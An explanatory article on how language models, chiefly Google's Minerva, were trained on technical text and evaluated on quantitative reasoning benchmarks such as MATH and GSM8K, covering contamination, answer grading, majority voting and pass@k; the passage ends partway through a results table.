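# Language models on quantitative reasoning benchmarks: what training on technical text achieved and how it was measured

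## The benchmarks, and what language models could do before 2022

Quantitative reasoning problems, such as school word problems, competition mathematics and physics exercises, are questions in words and notation that need calculation or derivation and have answers someone can check. Researchers test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on collections of these problems called benchmarks. In June 2022, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues described Minerva, a Google model trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. Minerva solved 50.3% of a benchmark of competition problems on which the previous best published score was 6.9%. They also asked whether a model that gets such answers right has worked them out or has seen them before, and researchers have disagreed about this since.

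### Models, tokens and prompts

Language models read and write text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token it knows comes next. To produce text, it picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Pretraining sets these numbers by going through an enormous body of text and changing them a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that came next. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters. Parameter counts had grown from 100 million to 17 billion by early 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion.

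The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also made it standard to test models without changing their parameters. In a few-shot prompt, the tester puts solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in that paper, before the question and lets the model continue the text. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on hundreds or thousands of examples of the task before the test. Unlike a fine-tuned score, a few-shot score implies that the model needed only a handful of examples, but whether that is true depends on what was in the pretraining text.

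The solved examples in a prompt can show only the answers or the full working. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two. In one example question, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model was then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. When the example gave only the answer, 11, the model answered 27. When the example also showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The step-by-step solution that a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought.

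### MATH and its 500-problem subset

Minerva became known for its results on the MATH benchmark. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The first questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are typically level 1, and AIME questions, from an invitational exam for strong contestants, are level 5.

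In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different groups of two marbles he can choose. He can choose two yellow marbles, which makes 1 group, or two marbles of different colours, which makes "4 choose 2" = 6 groups, so the answer is 7.

Every solution in MATH ends with its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. A grading program compares the boxed answer with the reference answer, ignoring differences of form such as 0.5 versus 1/2 or a missing unit. It does not check anything outside the box, so a solution with nonsensical reasoning scores the same as a sound one if their final answers match.

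To compare models with people, Hendrycks and colleagues drew 20 test problems at random and gave six university students an hour to solve them, with all calculation by hand. A student who does not like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. One who was ambivalent got 13, and two who like the subject got 14 and 15. A former contestant with a perfect AMC 10 score got 18, as did a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose only mistakes were in arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues presented this as a rough comparison. Each problem is worth five percentage points, and the 40% that later writers sometimes quote as "human performance" is the score of the one student who does not like mathematics.

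Many recent scores refer to MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test set that comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues were training models at OpenAI to judge the individual steps of solutions. They feared overfitting to the 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into training. They kept the other 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation, and showed that the mix of subjects and levels matched the full test set. Their system sampled many solutions per problem, used the trained judge to pick one, and solved 78.2% of the 500 problems.

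Later researchers adopted the subset because it takes less compute to run. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), for instance, lists 500 MATH problems as its test set. A score near 50% has a standard error of a little over two percentage points on 500 problems, against 0.7 points on all 5,000. A model trained on the step labels of Lightman and colleagues has seen most of the original test set, so only those 500 problems remain a fair test for it.

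### GSM8K and MMLU-STEM

GSM8K is much easier. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes problems designed to take several steps but require no concepts beyond early algebra, so that a bright middle-school pupil would be expected to solve every one. The set has about 8,500 problems, 1,319 of them for testing. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person gets. The solution is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each.

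Contractors wrote the GSM8K problems, which were not collected from the web, and this matters for the argument over memorisation. The writers were told not to reuse settings or templates, and similarity scores between problems were computed to catch those who did. They could, however, adapt seed questions generated by GPT-3 or use them unchanged. Other workers then solved every problem again, and disagreements remained on 1.7% of a re-checked sample, an early sign that answer keys could be unreliable.

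The third benchmark, MMLU-STEM, consists of 18 subjects that Lewkowycz and colleagues took from a much broader exam, MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to nutrition. Ten of the 18 subjects are biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics, each at high-school and college level. The other eight are abstract algebra, astronomy, computer security, conceptual physics, electrical engineering, elementary mathematics, high-school statistics and machine learning. In one high-school mathematics question, 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the task is to find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. The answer is 40, since 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps.

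Guessing earns 25% on the four-choice questions in MMLU-STEM, so its baseline is higher than that of MATH or GSM8K. Much of MMLU-STEM is not quantitative. When Lewkowycz and colleagues wrote prompts for it, they used a version of their mathematics prompt for only the seven subjects that rely on equations. Many questions in the other subjects ask for a fact. They also built OCWCourses, a test of 272 undergraduate science problems.

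### Scores before Minerva

In 2020 GPT-3 got 36.7% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU with a few-shot prompt, and its three smaller versions scored within about one percentage point of chance. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects across the whole exam involved mathematics or calculation. When asked to continue a text on the order of operations, GPT-3 correctly stated that parentheses come first, but it didn't apply the rule and completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3.

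MATH was harder still. The best published score at the time, 6.9%, came from the largest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues first trained the model on 23 gigabytes of exercises, partly from the teaching site Khan Academy and partly from their own scripts for the algebra program Mathematica, and then fine-tuned it on the MATH training problems. It solved about 15% of level 1 problems and 4% of level 5 problems. GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, scored 5.2% when prompted with eight problems and only their final answers.

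At this stage, writing out a solution before the answer lowered the GPT-2 model's score from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake made the rest of the solution wrong. Even when given all of the official solution except the final answer, a 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 reached the correct answer only about 40% of the time.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) estimated that, if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same slow rate, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which is impractical. It concluded that progress would "likely need new algorithmic advancements". The estimate can be reproduced from the paper's GPT-2 scores. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases,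 and 1.5 billion times 10²⁶ is roughly 10³⁵.

This was a reasonable forecast of what size alone would do. The same line puts a model of 540 billion parameters at about 10%. PaLM, the Google model of that size from which Minerva was later built, scored 8.8% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it with a few-shot prompt in 2022. The match is rough, since GPT-2 had trained on MATH problems and PaLM had not. But the line held everything except size fixed, and Minerva passed 40% the same year with PaLM's parameter count, after different training and with many sampled solutions per problem.

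The MATH paper had mixed evidence on whether training on mathematical text helps. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters that had trained on the exercises did as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not. But when Hendrycks and colleagues added about 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from Math StackExchange to the training data, the score of a slightly larger GPT-2 fell from 6.2% to 6.0%. In 2021, that result gave little reason to expect that training on mathematical web pages would help.

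Comparing Minerva with the 6.9% score also overstates its improvement, because that score was out of date by mid-2022. No one had published a MATH score for the recent large models, so Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, the newest model OpenAI offered to the public. It solved 19.1% of the problems, which is a fairer baseline for Minerva.

Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning alone would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, and they instead trained a second model, called a verifier, to judge solutions. They fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained the verifier on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system submitted the one with the highest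 verifier score. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

The verifier's training labels were based only on final answers, so some solutions with bad reasoning counted as correct. Sampling more than 400 solutions made the results worse, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly. A small verifier worked well with a large generator, so Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the verifier may often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the work.

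The 2021 GSM8K models also had a calculator. Their training solutions were annotated with short bracketed expressions, such as 4*2=8, in the middle of sentences. Whenever the model wrote one at test time, a program computed the result and replaced whatever the model would have put after the equals sign. A GSM8K score from 2021 is therefore the score of a language model, a verifier and a calculator together. It measures how well the model set up the calculations but gives little evidence of whether it could do the arithmetic itself.

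Written-out steps were essential on GSM8K, although they had not helped GPT-2 on MATH. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. GSM8K steps are easy, and writing them down helps a model that gets most of them right. Without fine-tuning, models needed far more parameters to benefit. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompts helped only at around 100 billion parameters, and that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps.

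With eight worked examples and no verifier, PaLM scored higher on GSM8K than OpenAI's system, the previous best. Wei and colleagues then tested why writing out the steps helps. Prompting for only the equation helped little on GSM8K. Having the model print a row of dots, which gave it extra computation without content, did no better than the ordinary prompt, and neither did putting the reasoning after the answer. The gain seems to come from writing the intermediate results before the answer. Before Minerva, PaLM's best GSM8K score was 74.4%, from a majority vote over 40 sampled solutions, and the best published result on MMLU-STEM was 54.9%, by DeepMind's Chinchilla.

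### What counts as memorising

Any of these scores could have several explanations, and much of the argument about them comes from writers having different explanations in mind. The marble problem is an example.

A model's pretraining data may have included this question with its official solution, and the model may reproduce that solution. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the strong form of memorisation. In their weaker form, the model reproduces a different solution to the same question, such as one from a homework forum that lists the pairs one by one. The weaker form is harder to detect because the model's text will not resemble the official solution. In both cases, the score does not measure whether the model can solve the marble problem.

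The likelihood that test problems appeared in a model's training data depends on the benchmark. Competition problems have been public for decades, and Lightman and colleagues pointed out that people discuss those in the MATH test set in several places online. They removed matching text from their own training data but could not guarantee that no test problems remained, because a string search misses rephrased versions posted online. MMLU's questions came from freely available web sources. Contractors wrote new problems for GSM8K, but anyone has been able to download them with their answers since 2021.

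A model that has never seen the problem about Tom and his marbles may still be familiar with its type. If it has seen thousands of exercises about drawing two objects when some are identical, it may just fill in the numbers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make this point about GSM8K in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. Solving a fourth GSM8K problem after seeing three may take real multi-step reasoning, but solving another after seeing 10,000 can be closer to "muscle memory".

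*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which pretraining data can spoil a test. Test data contamination means that the data included the test questions themselves, or close copies. Task contamination means that the data included training examples of the same task, so a score reported as few-shot is not really few-shot. Both of Lewkowycz and colleagues' forms of memorisation are test data contamination. A search that finds no copy of any test question can rule out that kind but not task contamination, which could come from the roughly 7,500 public training problems in each of MATH and GSM8K.

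Li and Flanigan's evidence is only suggestive for mathematics. They ran 12 models on 16 classification datasets and found that the models beat a trivial baseline far more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones. But none of the 16 is a mathematics test, and they had removed GSM8K from the comparison because it was too hard for the models of the time. They also warn that searching training data can prove contamination but can't rule it out, because formats and wording vary.

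Familiarity with a kind of problem does not obviously count against a model. Students prepare for competitions by working through past problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues supplied 7,500 training problems so that models could learn "useful heuristics". Task contamination makes a few-shot score a misleading measure of how quickly a model learns a new kind of problem, but it matters much less when the score is used to judge whether the model can do school arithmetic.

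The remaining possibility is that the model carries out a procedure on a problem unlike those it has trained on. Nwadike and colleagues similarly define reasoning as a search. The solver turns the problem x into a first intermediate result, s₁ = f₁(x), turns that into a second, s₂ = f₂(s₁), and continues until some test shows that it has reached the goal. Both the choice of each step and the decision to stop must depend on the results so far, so a fixed recipe of any length does not qualify. They class solving the practised 10,001st word problem as "comprehension", meaning learned association. This definition is strict, because a model that has learned from practice which operations to use, and in what order, must still get each result right with new numbers and carry it to the next line. Many people would call that a modest kind of reasoning.

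A solution can combine recall with reasoning. In a question from India's engineering entrance exam, the first n natural numbers have variance 10, the first m even numbers have variance 16, and the task is to find m + n. Minerva wrote down the formulas (n² − 1)/12 and (m² − 1)/3 without deriving them, solved for n = 11 and m = 7, and answered 18. It almost certainly remembered the formulas, but it would have to redo the algebra if the question gave different variances.

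## How Minerva was trained

Minerva learned facts such as the variance formulas in that exam question from its training text. Lewkowycz and colleagues started with three PaLM models that Google had already pretrained, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and kept training them to predict the next token, now mostly on scientific and mathematical text. They called this "unsupervised finetuning", but it is now more commonly called continued pretraining.

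### The mix of text

| Source | Share of training | Size | Cutoff date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 47.5% | 17.5 billion tokens (60 GB) | January 2022 |
| Papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers | 47.5% | 21.0 billion tokens (58 GB) | February 2021 |
| General text | 5% | over 100 billion tokens | as in PaLM's own data |

The shares are the proportions of training drawn from each source. Web pages and papers had equal shares, but there were fewer web tokens, so the models trained on the web pages more often. Lewkowycz and colleagues sampled the general text at random from PaLM's pretraining data, the only part of the mix that the models had already been trained on. Including some familiar text is a common precaution against a model losing general abilities as it specialises.

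The arXiv half of the training data predates the papers that introduced MATH (March 2021) and GSM8K (October 2021), so it contains neither paper. The web half runs to January 2022, by which time both benchmarks were public. Copied test questions that Minerva could have memorised were therefore more likely to come from the web pages, and Lewkowycz and colleagues searched for them there.

### Preparing the papers

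The papers were the easier half to prepare because their formulas were already text. They were written in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\frac{a}{b}` prints a over b.

Lewkowycz and colleagues started with 2 million papers. They joined each paper's files into one and deleted the authors' comments from the source. They also cut everything before the first section heading and after the appendix or bibliography heading, then put the title and abstract back at the top. They dropped papers that were longer than 75,000 tokens, had no section headings, were empty after this cleaning, or averaged more than 0.6 tokens per character. The text of the remaining 1.2 million papers averages about 0.36 tokens per character, so the last rule probably removed papers unusually dense in digits and symbols.

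Cutting the appendices removed the full proofs of many papers. Training also split each paper into passages of at most 2,048 tokens, while the average paper has about 17,500, so no passage could contain a long argument in full.

### Keeping the formulas on web pages

Before training, developers run web pages through an extractor, a program that keeps the readable text and discards the code for menus, layout and scripts. This can also delete the mathematics, because many pages store formulas in the code as LaTeX, which a script called MathJax turns into displayed symbols when the page opens in a browser. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) wrote in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model, that standard cleaning often removes symbols that a formula needs to keep its meaning.

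*Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a page from an online physics textbook, one from its own collection and one from MegaMath-Web, a collection from *MegaMath* (2025). The example on the page calculates how much ice melts in a day inside a Styrofoam box. The table shows the text that follows "The rate of heat transfer by conduction is given by" in each version.

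| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| As a reader sees it | Q/t = kA(T₂ − T₁)/d |
| MegaMath-Web | = |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | `\frac{Q}{t} = \frac{kA(T_2-T_1)}{d}` |

The formula gives the heat that flows through the wall each second from the wall's conductivity k, area A and thickness d and the temperatures on its two sides. MegaMath-Web's version of the page is missing the formula, the inside and outside temperatures in the question (0 and 35 degrees), and the list of known quantities, but it keeps the answer, 3.44 kg. With the full page, a reader can check that 0.010 × 0.950 × 35 / 0.025 is 13.3 joules per second, which melts 3.44 kg of ice in a day. A model trained on the damaged version can learn which words usually surround a calculation, but not how to do this one.

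Such losses can lower test scores. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three extractors over the same web pages with tables and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version, mixed with general web text. On questions about tables, the best of the three models scored 11.9%, while the model whose extractor generally removed tables scored 1.6%. Their experiment did not test formulas, but a model can't learn from deleted equations either.

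Lewkowycz and colleagues used a few simple rules to preserve most of the formulas in web pages. They kept only pages whose code contained the string `<math` or `MathJax-Element-`, both signs of a formula. About 80% of these pages stored their formulas in a form that was easy to recover. Some had LaTeX, or a simpler notation called AsciiMath, inside a labelled script tag. Others used MathML, which describes a formula piece by piece in tags, and included the LaTeX version as a note. The pipeline copied the LaTeX or AsciiMath into the text and deleted the rest of the formula's code, which often repeated the formula in MathML. The other 20% of pages generally had their formulas in MathML, which the pipeline discarded. Lewkowycz and colleagues then kept only the pages in English.

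Later pipelines recover some of what Minerva's discarded. The *MegaMath* pipeline converts MathML to LaTeX, but the ice-box page shows that a pipeline with special rules for formulas can still miss them. *AICC* (2025), which describes another large web collection, reports that common extractors still damage or remove MathJax formulas.

Minerva's rules also seem to have depended on a copy of the web that only Google had. Paster and colleagues (2023), in *OpenWebMath*, applied them to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found very few of the tags the rules rely on. In a typical page's original code, formulas sit between dollar signs or similar marks. MathJax replaces them with tags only when a browser runs the script, but Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts. Half of the documents in the OpenWebMath collection had formulas between such marks within a line of text,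 and only 1% had them in script tags. Paster and colleagues suspect that Google worked from pages whose scripts had already run.

Minerva's training recipe was harder to copy than it looks, particularly because Google never released the data. Dollar signs can enclose mathematics on a web page, but they also mark prices, so Paster and colleagues used each page's scripts, LaTeX commands and vocabulary to judge whether the signs enclosed mathematics. Their open collection has 14.7 billion tokens. The larger version of Nemotron-CC-Math has 133 billion, over three times as many as Minerva's technical text.

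### Computing time and repetition

Each training step updated the model's parameters once, using a batch of 2,048-token passages. The batch held 128 passages for the two smaller models and 32 for the largest. The 8-billion-parameter model trained for 624,000 steps, or about 164 billion tokens. Training ran on Google's TPU v4 processors, which are built for neural networks. The table gives Google's label for each configuration.

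| Model | Steps | Tokens | TPU configuration | Days | Passes over web pages | Passes over papers | Passes over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 624,000 | 164 billion | v4-128 | 14 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 62 billion | 416,000 | 109 billion | v4-512 | 17 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 540 billion | 399,000 | 26 billion | v4-1024 | 29 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, kept falling on the schedule begun in pretraining. Lewkowycz and colleagues then added 4% more steps with the rate cut to a tenth. The largest PaLM went through more steps on technical text than in pretraining, which took only 257,000, but its pretraining batches were much larger, so the step counts overstate how much of its training was on technical text.

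The largest model was trained on the fewest tokens because each token required more computation. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the 540-billion-parameter model's 26 billion tokens took about ten times as much computation as the 8-billion-parameter model's 164 billion. Lewkowycz and colleagues called the largest model "highly undertrained" compared with the smaller two, although it scored highest.

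The last three columns of the table are calculated from the training mix. Technical text made up 95% of the 8-billion-parameter model's 164 billion tokens, or about 156 billion. The technical dataset contains 38.5 billion tokens, so the model went through it about four times.

Each reading makes a passage's exact wording a little more probable, so a model that has read a worked solution four times is more likely to be able to reproduce it than one that has read it once. Developers remove near-copies from training data partly to reduce the risk of such memorisation, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do.

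The 540-billion-parameter model, which scored 50.3% on MATH, had the least opportunity to memorise any one page. If training went through the data without repeats, this model never received about three in ten of the web pages and four in ten of the papers. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested for memorisation on the 62-billion-parameter model, which had gone through the text about four times as often.

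The pass counts can't settle the matter, however. Larger models generally retain more from a single pass. A popular competition problem may also appear on a dozen sites, so a model would be trained on it a dozen times in one pass. Lewkowycz and colleagues don't list a step for removing near-copies, though many may already have been removed from the web collection they started with. The counts also exclude PaLM's original pretraining data.

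### What the training left out

Minerva is a base model, meaning it has only learned to predict text. It did not go through the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that most chatbots get after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Lewkowycz and colleagues also didn't train Minerva on the benchmarks' training problems, and it had no calculator or other program to use, so it had to do its arithmetic as text.

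The Minerva paper describes no supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions, and it names only the three sources in the mix above. Some later accounts get this wrong. In *Thinking Machines*, a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) call Minerva "the canonical instance of a supervised imitation paradigm". They write that it went through extensive supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions and that its main limitation is its dependence on them. They also list textbook problems among its sources.

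The survey's description of Minerva also doesn't fit the survey's own definition of supervised fine-tuning, which requires pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Minerva trained on running text without such pairs. The confusion may come from the word "finetuning" in the Minerva paper, or from the four solved examples in Minerva's few-shot prompt for MATH, which were not used in training.

In a side experiment, Lewkowycz and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter models on the MATH training problems. It raised PaLM's score from 1.5% to 5.6%, but Minerva's fell slightly, from 14.1% to between 12.9% and 13.4%, depending on the prompt. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning helps less as the unlabelled training text gets better and more varied. The published Minerva scores come from models without this fine-tuning.

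Minerva may still have seen worked solutions during training. When Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the web pages for text resembling MATH problems, many of the closest matches came from homework-help sites, which post questions followed by answers. Training on these pages is similar to practising on worked examples, except that nobody had chosen the examples or checked the answers. Researchers who fine-tune a model on a set of solutions know which ones it has trained on, but finding them in 17.5 billion tokens of web pages requires a search.

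## Benchmark scores: how answers were produced, checked and counted

A base model only continues text, so evaluators have to present each problem in a way that makes a solution the natural continuation, then find the answer in the model's output. Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH depends on how Google did both, and on giving the model 64 attempts at every problem.

### One problem from prompt to mark

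In one level 4 algebra problem from MATH, a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 passes through (5, 10), and the task is to find the y-coordinate of the point where the line crosses the y-axis. The correct answer is −10.

Lewkowycz and colleagues put the same four solved problems before every question in the test set. They drew eight examples at random from MATH, dropped those containing drawing commands, and picked four short enough for most questions to fit alongside them in 1,024 tokens. One problem is to find how many times Terrell must lift two 15-pound weights to match 12 lifts of two 20-pound ones. Another is to find the determinant of a product of two matrices. Each solution ends with the same wording around its answer, as in "The final answer is $24$. I hope it is correct." When the examples and question together exceeded 1,024 tokens, the testing program cut the excess from the beginning,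 which removed part of the first example but left the question whole.

Minerva could then write up to 512 tokens. On the line problem, the 62-billion-parameter model wrote that parallel lines have the same slope, set up y − 10 = 4(x − 5), simplified this to y = 4x − 10, and substituted x = 0 to get −10. The shorter official solution starts from y = 4x + b and substitutes the point (5, 10) to find b.

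The grading program searched the output for the fixed closing sentence and took the answer from it. If a solution had not reached that sentence after 512 tokens, there was no answer to grade. The sentence also marks where the program should stop reading. This matters with a base model because each solution in the prompt is followed by another problem, and the model may continue the pattern by writing a new problem after its solution.

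The program then standardised the answer. It kept only what followed the last equals sign, so "b = −10" became −10. It deleted words such as "dollars", "degrees" and "ways", removed boxes and bold type, and turned 1,000 into 1000. Lewkowycz and colleagues wrote these rules after reading the reference answers and samples from both Minerva and OpenAI's davinci-002. Rules based on Minerva's output alone could have favoured Minerva.

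Finally, the program passed both answers to SymPy, a free Python algebra library. SymPy subtracted one from the other and simplified the difference, and the answers matched if the result was zero. This check recognizes equal answers written differently, such as 1/√3 and √3/3. If the simplification took more than five seconds, the answer counted as wrong. Compared with exact text matching, the SymPy check raised Minerva's MATH scores by between 0.8 and 1.2 points and davinci-002's by 0.4. Like the original MATH grader, the program checked only the final answer, so a right answer reached by faulty working (a false positive) earned full marks.

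### OCWCourses

Lewkowycz and colleagues built OCWCourses to test models on multi-step problems in university science, using MIT OpenCourseWare, the course materials that MIT publishes free online. One course on solid-state chemistry supplies 97 of the 272 problems and therefore determines more than a third of the score. Another 53 problems come from astronomy, 48 from differential equations, 26 from dynamics and control, and 18 from microeconomics. The other 30 come from special relativity, physical chemistry, ecology, and information and entropy.

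The contractors who prepared the problems were told to make each one solvable without any other source, rewriting it if it referred to lecture notes, and to delete it if finding the missing material took more than about five minutes. They also marked the final answer in each solution or, if there was none, tried to define one. Lewkowycz and colleagues left out proofs and open-ended questions because a program can't grade them.

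The remaining problems have 191 numerical answers and 81 symbolic ones, such as an equation or a formula. SymPy compared the symbolic answers. For the numerical ones, the program removed any unit on a fixed list and compared the numbers, so an answer with a wrong unit from the list could still be marked correct. The code in the paper accepts a 1% difference only for numbers very close to zero, such as the energy of an electron in joules. Other numbers must agree to about one part in 100,000, so an answer of 13.3 would be marked wrong if the correct answer were 13.33.

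The printed code also has a bug. When two numbers agree exactly, it checks whether their difference, zero, is less than 1% of their mean. If the numbers are negative, so is their mean, and the test fails, so a model that correctly answered −1 would get no mark. If Lewkowycz and colleagues used the code as printed, their OCWCourses scores are too low for every model, by an amount that depends on how many of the 191 answers are negative.

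### Majority voting and pass@k

For their single-answer scores on MATH, GSM8K and OCWCourses, Lewkowycz and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives one solution per problem. To get several different solutions, they sampled tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. A temperature of 0.6 made likely tokens even likelier, and nucleus sampling excluded the least likely tokens, which made up the last 5% of probability.

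In majority voting, the program submits the most common final answer among the sampled solutions. Maj1@k is the score from voting over k samples. There are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually few ways to get it right, so the right answer tends to recur more often than any particular wrong one. Lewkowycz and colleagues compare the truth to a Schelling point, the choice that people converge on when they cannot confer.

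Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is right. It does not measure how well a model would answer questions in practice, because only someone with the answer key would know which sample to pick.

An invented case with two problems shows the difference. On the first, the model answers correctly in 40% of samples, and its wrong answers are all different. On the second, it answers correctly in only 10% of samples, a tempting mistake leads to the same wrong answer in 50%, and the other 40% are wrong answers that all differ. The table gives the chance of solving each problem, with ties in the vote broken at random.

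| Samples | Scattered errors: vote | Scattered errors: pass@k | Common mistake: vote | Common mistake: pass@k | Average: vote | Average: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 71% | 92% | 7% | 41% | 39% | 67% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Voting doubles the average score, but adding samples eventually stops helping because, with enough of them, the most common answer is the one the model is most likely to produce. If that answer is wrong, voting lowers the score. On the problem with the common mistake, a single attempt succeeds one time in ten, and a vote over 64 attempts almost never does. Pass@k keeps rising with more samples as long as the right answer has any chance of appearing. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses include the right option 99% of the time.

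With majority voting, Minerva needed only 64 samples per problem on MATH, and 16 on GSM8K, to reach 97% of the accuracy it got with a large number of samples. Its pass@k was still rising at those sample counts.

Researchers still report pass@k for current models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked the answers of leading models. Once flawed questions were removed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass@4 above 90% on every physics benchmark. The paper recommends mean@4, the average score over four attempts, as the better guide to how reliable a single attempt is.

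### How small a lead a vote can detect

Lewkowycz and colleagues also estimated how far ahead the leading answer must be for a vote to identify it. Suppose the model gives its most common answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. Among k samples, the share of votes for an answer with probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/k). They treat the two answers as indistinguishable if the ranges of two standard errors around them overlap:

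p₁ − 2√(p₁(1 − p₁)/k) < p₂ + 2√(p₂(1 − p₂)/k)

Collecting the probabilities on the left gives

p₁ − p₂ < 2[√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))] / √k

and squaring both sides and solving for k gives

k < 4[√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The paper's version of the last formula omits the square on the bracket. This does not affect its conclusion, which uses the bracket's largest possible value. Each square root is at most 1/2, reached when the probability is 1/2, so the bracket and its square are both at most 1. Therefore k < 4/(p₁ − p₂)², and with 64 samples the smallest gap a vote can reliably detect is 2/√64 = 0.25. The missing square does matter for less common answers. To separate probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, the corrected formula requires about 430 samples and the printed one about 830.

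Lewkowycz and colleagues call 0.25 a very rough estimate, and it is a cautious one. If the right answer has probability 0.30 and the most common wrong one 0.20, the right answer leads by 6.4 votes out of 64 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6. It therefore gets more votes than the wrong one almost nine times in ten, even though the gap in probability is only 0.10. By the same two-standard-error rule, the leading answer's probability is clearly above zero only if it exceeds 1/(1 + k/4) with k samples, or about 0.06 with 64.

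### The results

The table gives all the main results. Votes on MATH used 256 samples per problem for the two smaller models and 64 for the largest. On GSM8K they used 100 and 40, respectively. For all models, votes used 64 samples per problem on OCWCourses and 16 on MMLU-STEM.

| Model | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.1% | 22.0% |
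| Minerva, 8 billion | 14.1% | 7.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Minerva, 8 billion, vote | 25.4% | 12.5% | 28.4% | 43.4% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 4.4% | 5.9% | 33.0% | 39.1% |
| Minerva, 62 billion | 27.6% | 12.9% | 52.4% | 53.9% |
| Minerva, 62 billion, vote | 43.4% | 23.5% | 68.5% | 63.5% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 8.8% | 7.1% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Minerva, 540 billion | 33.6% | 17.6% | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Minerva, 540 billion, vote | 50.3% | 30.8% | 78.5% | 75.0% |
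| davinci-002 | 19.1% | 14.8% | – | – |
| Best published before | 6.9% | – | 74.4% | 54.9% |

Because PaLM and Minerva have the same parameter counts, the table separates the effect of the extra training from the effect of voting. For the largest model, the gains in percentage points are:

| Benchmark | PaLM | Extra training | Voting | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8% | +24.8 | +16.7 | 50.3% |
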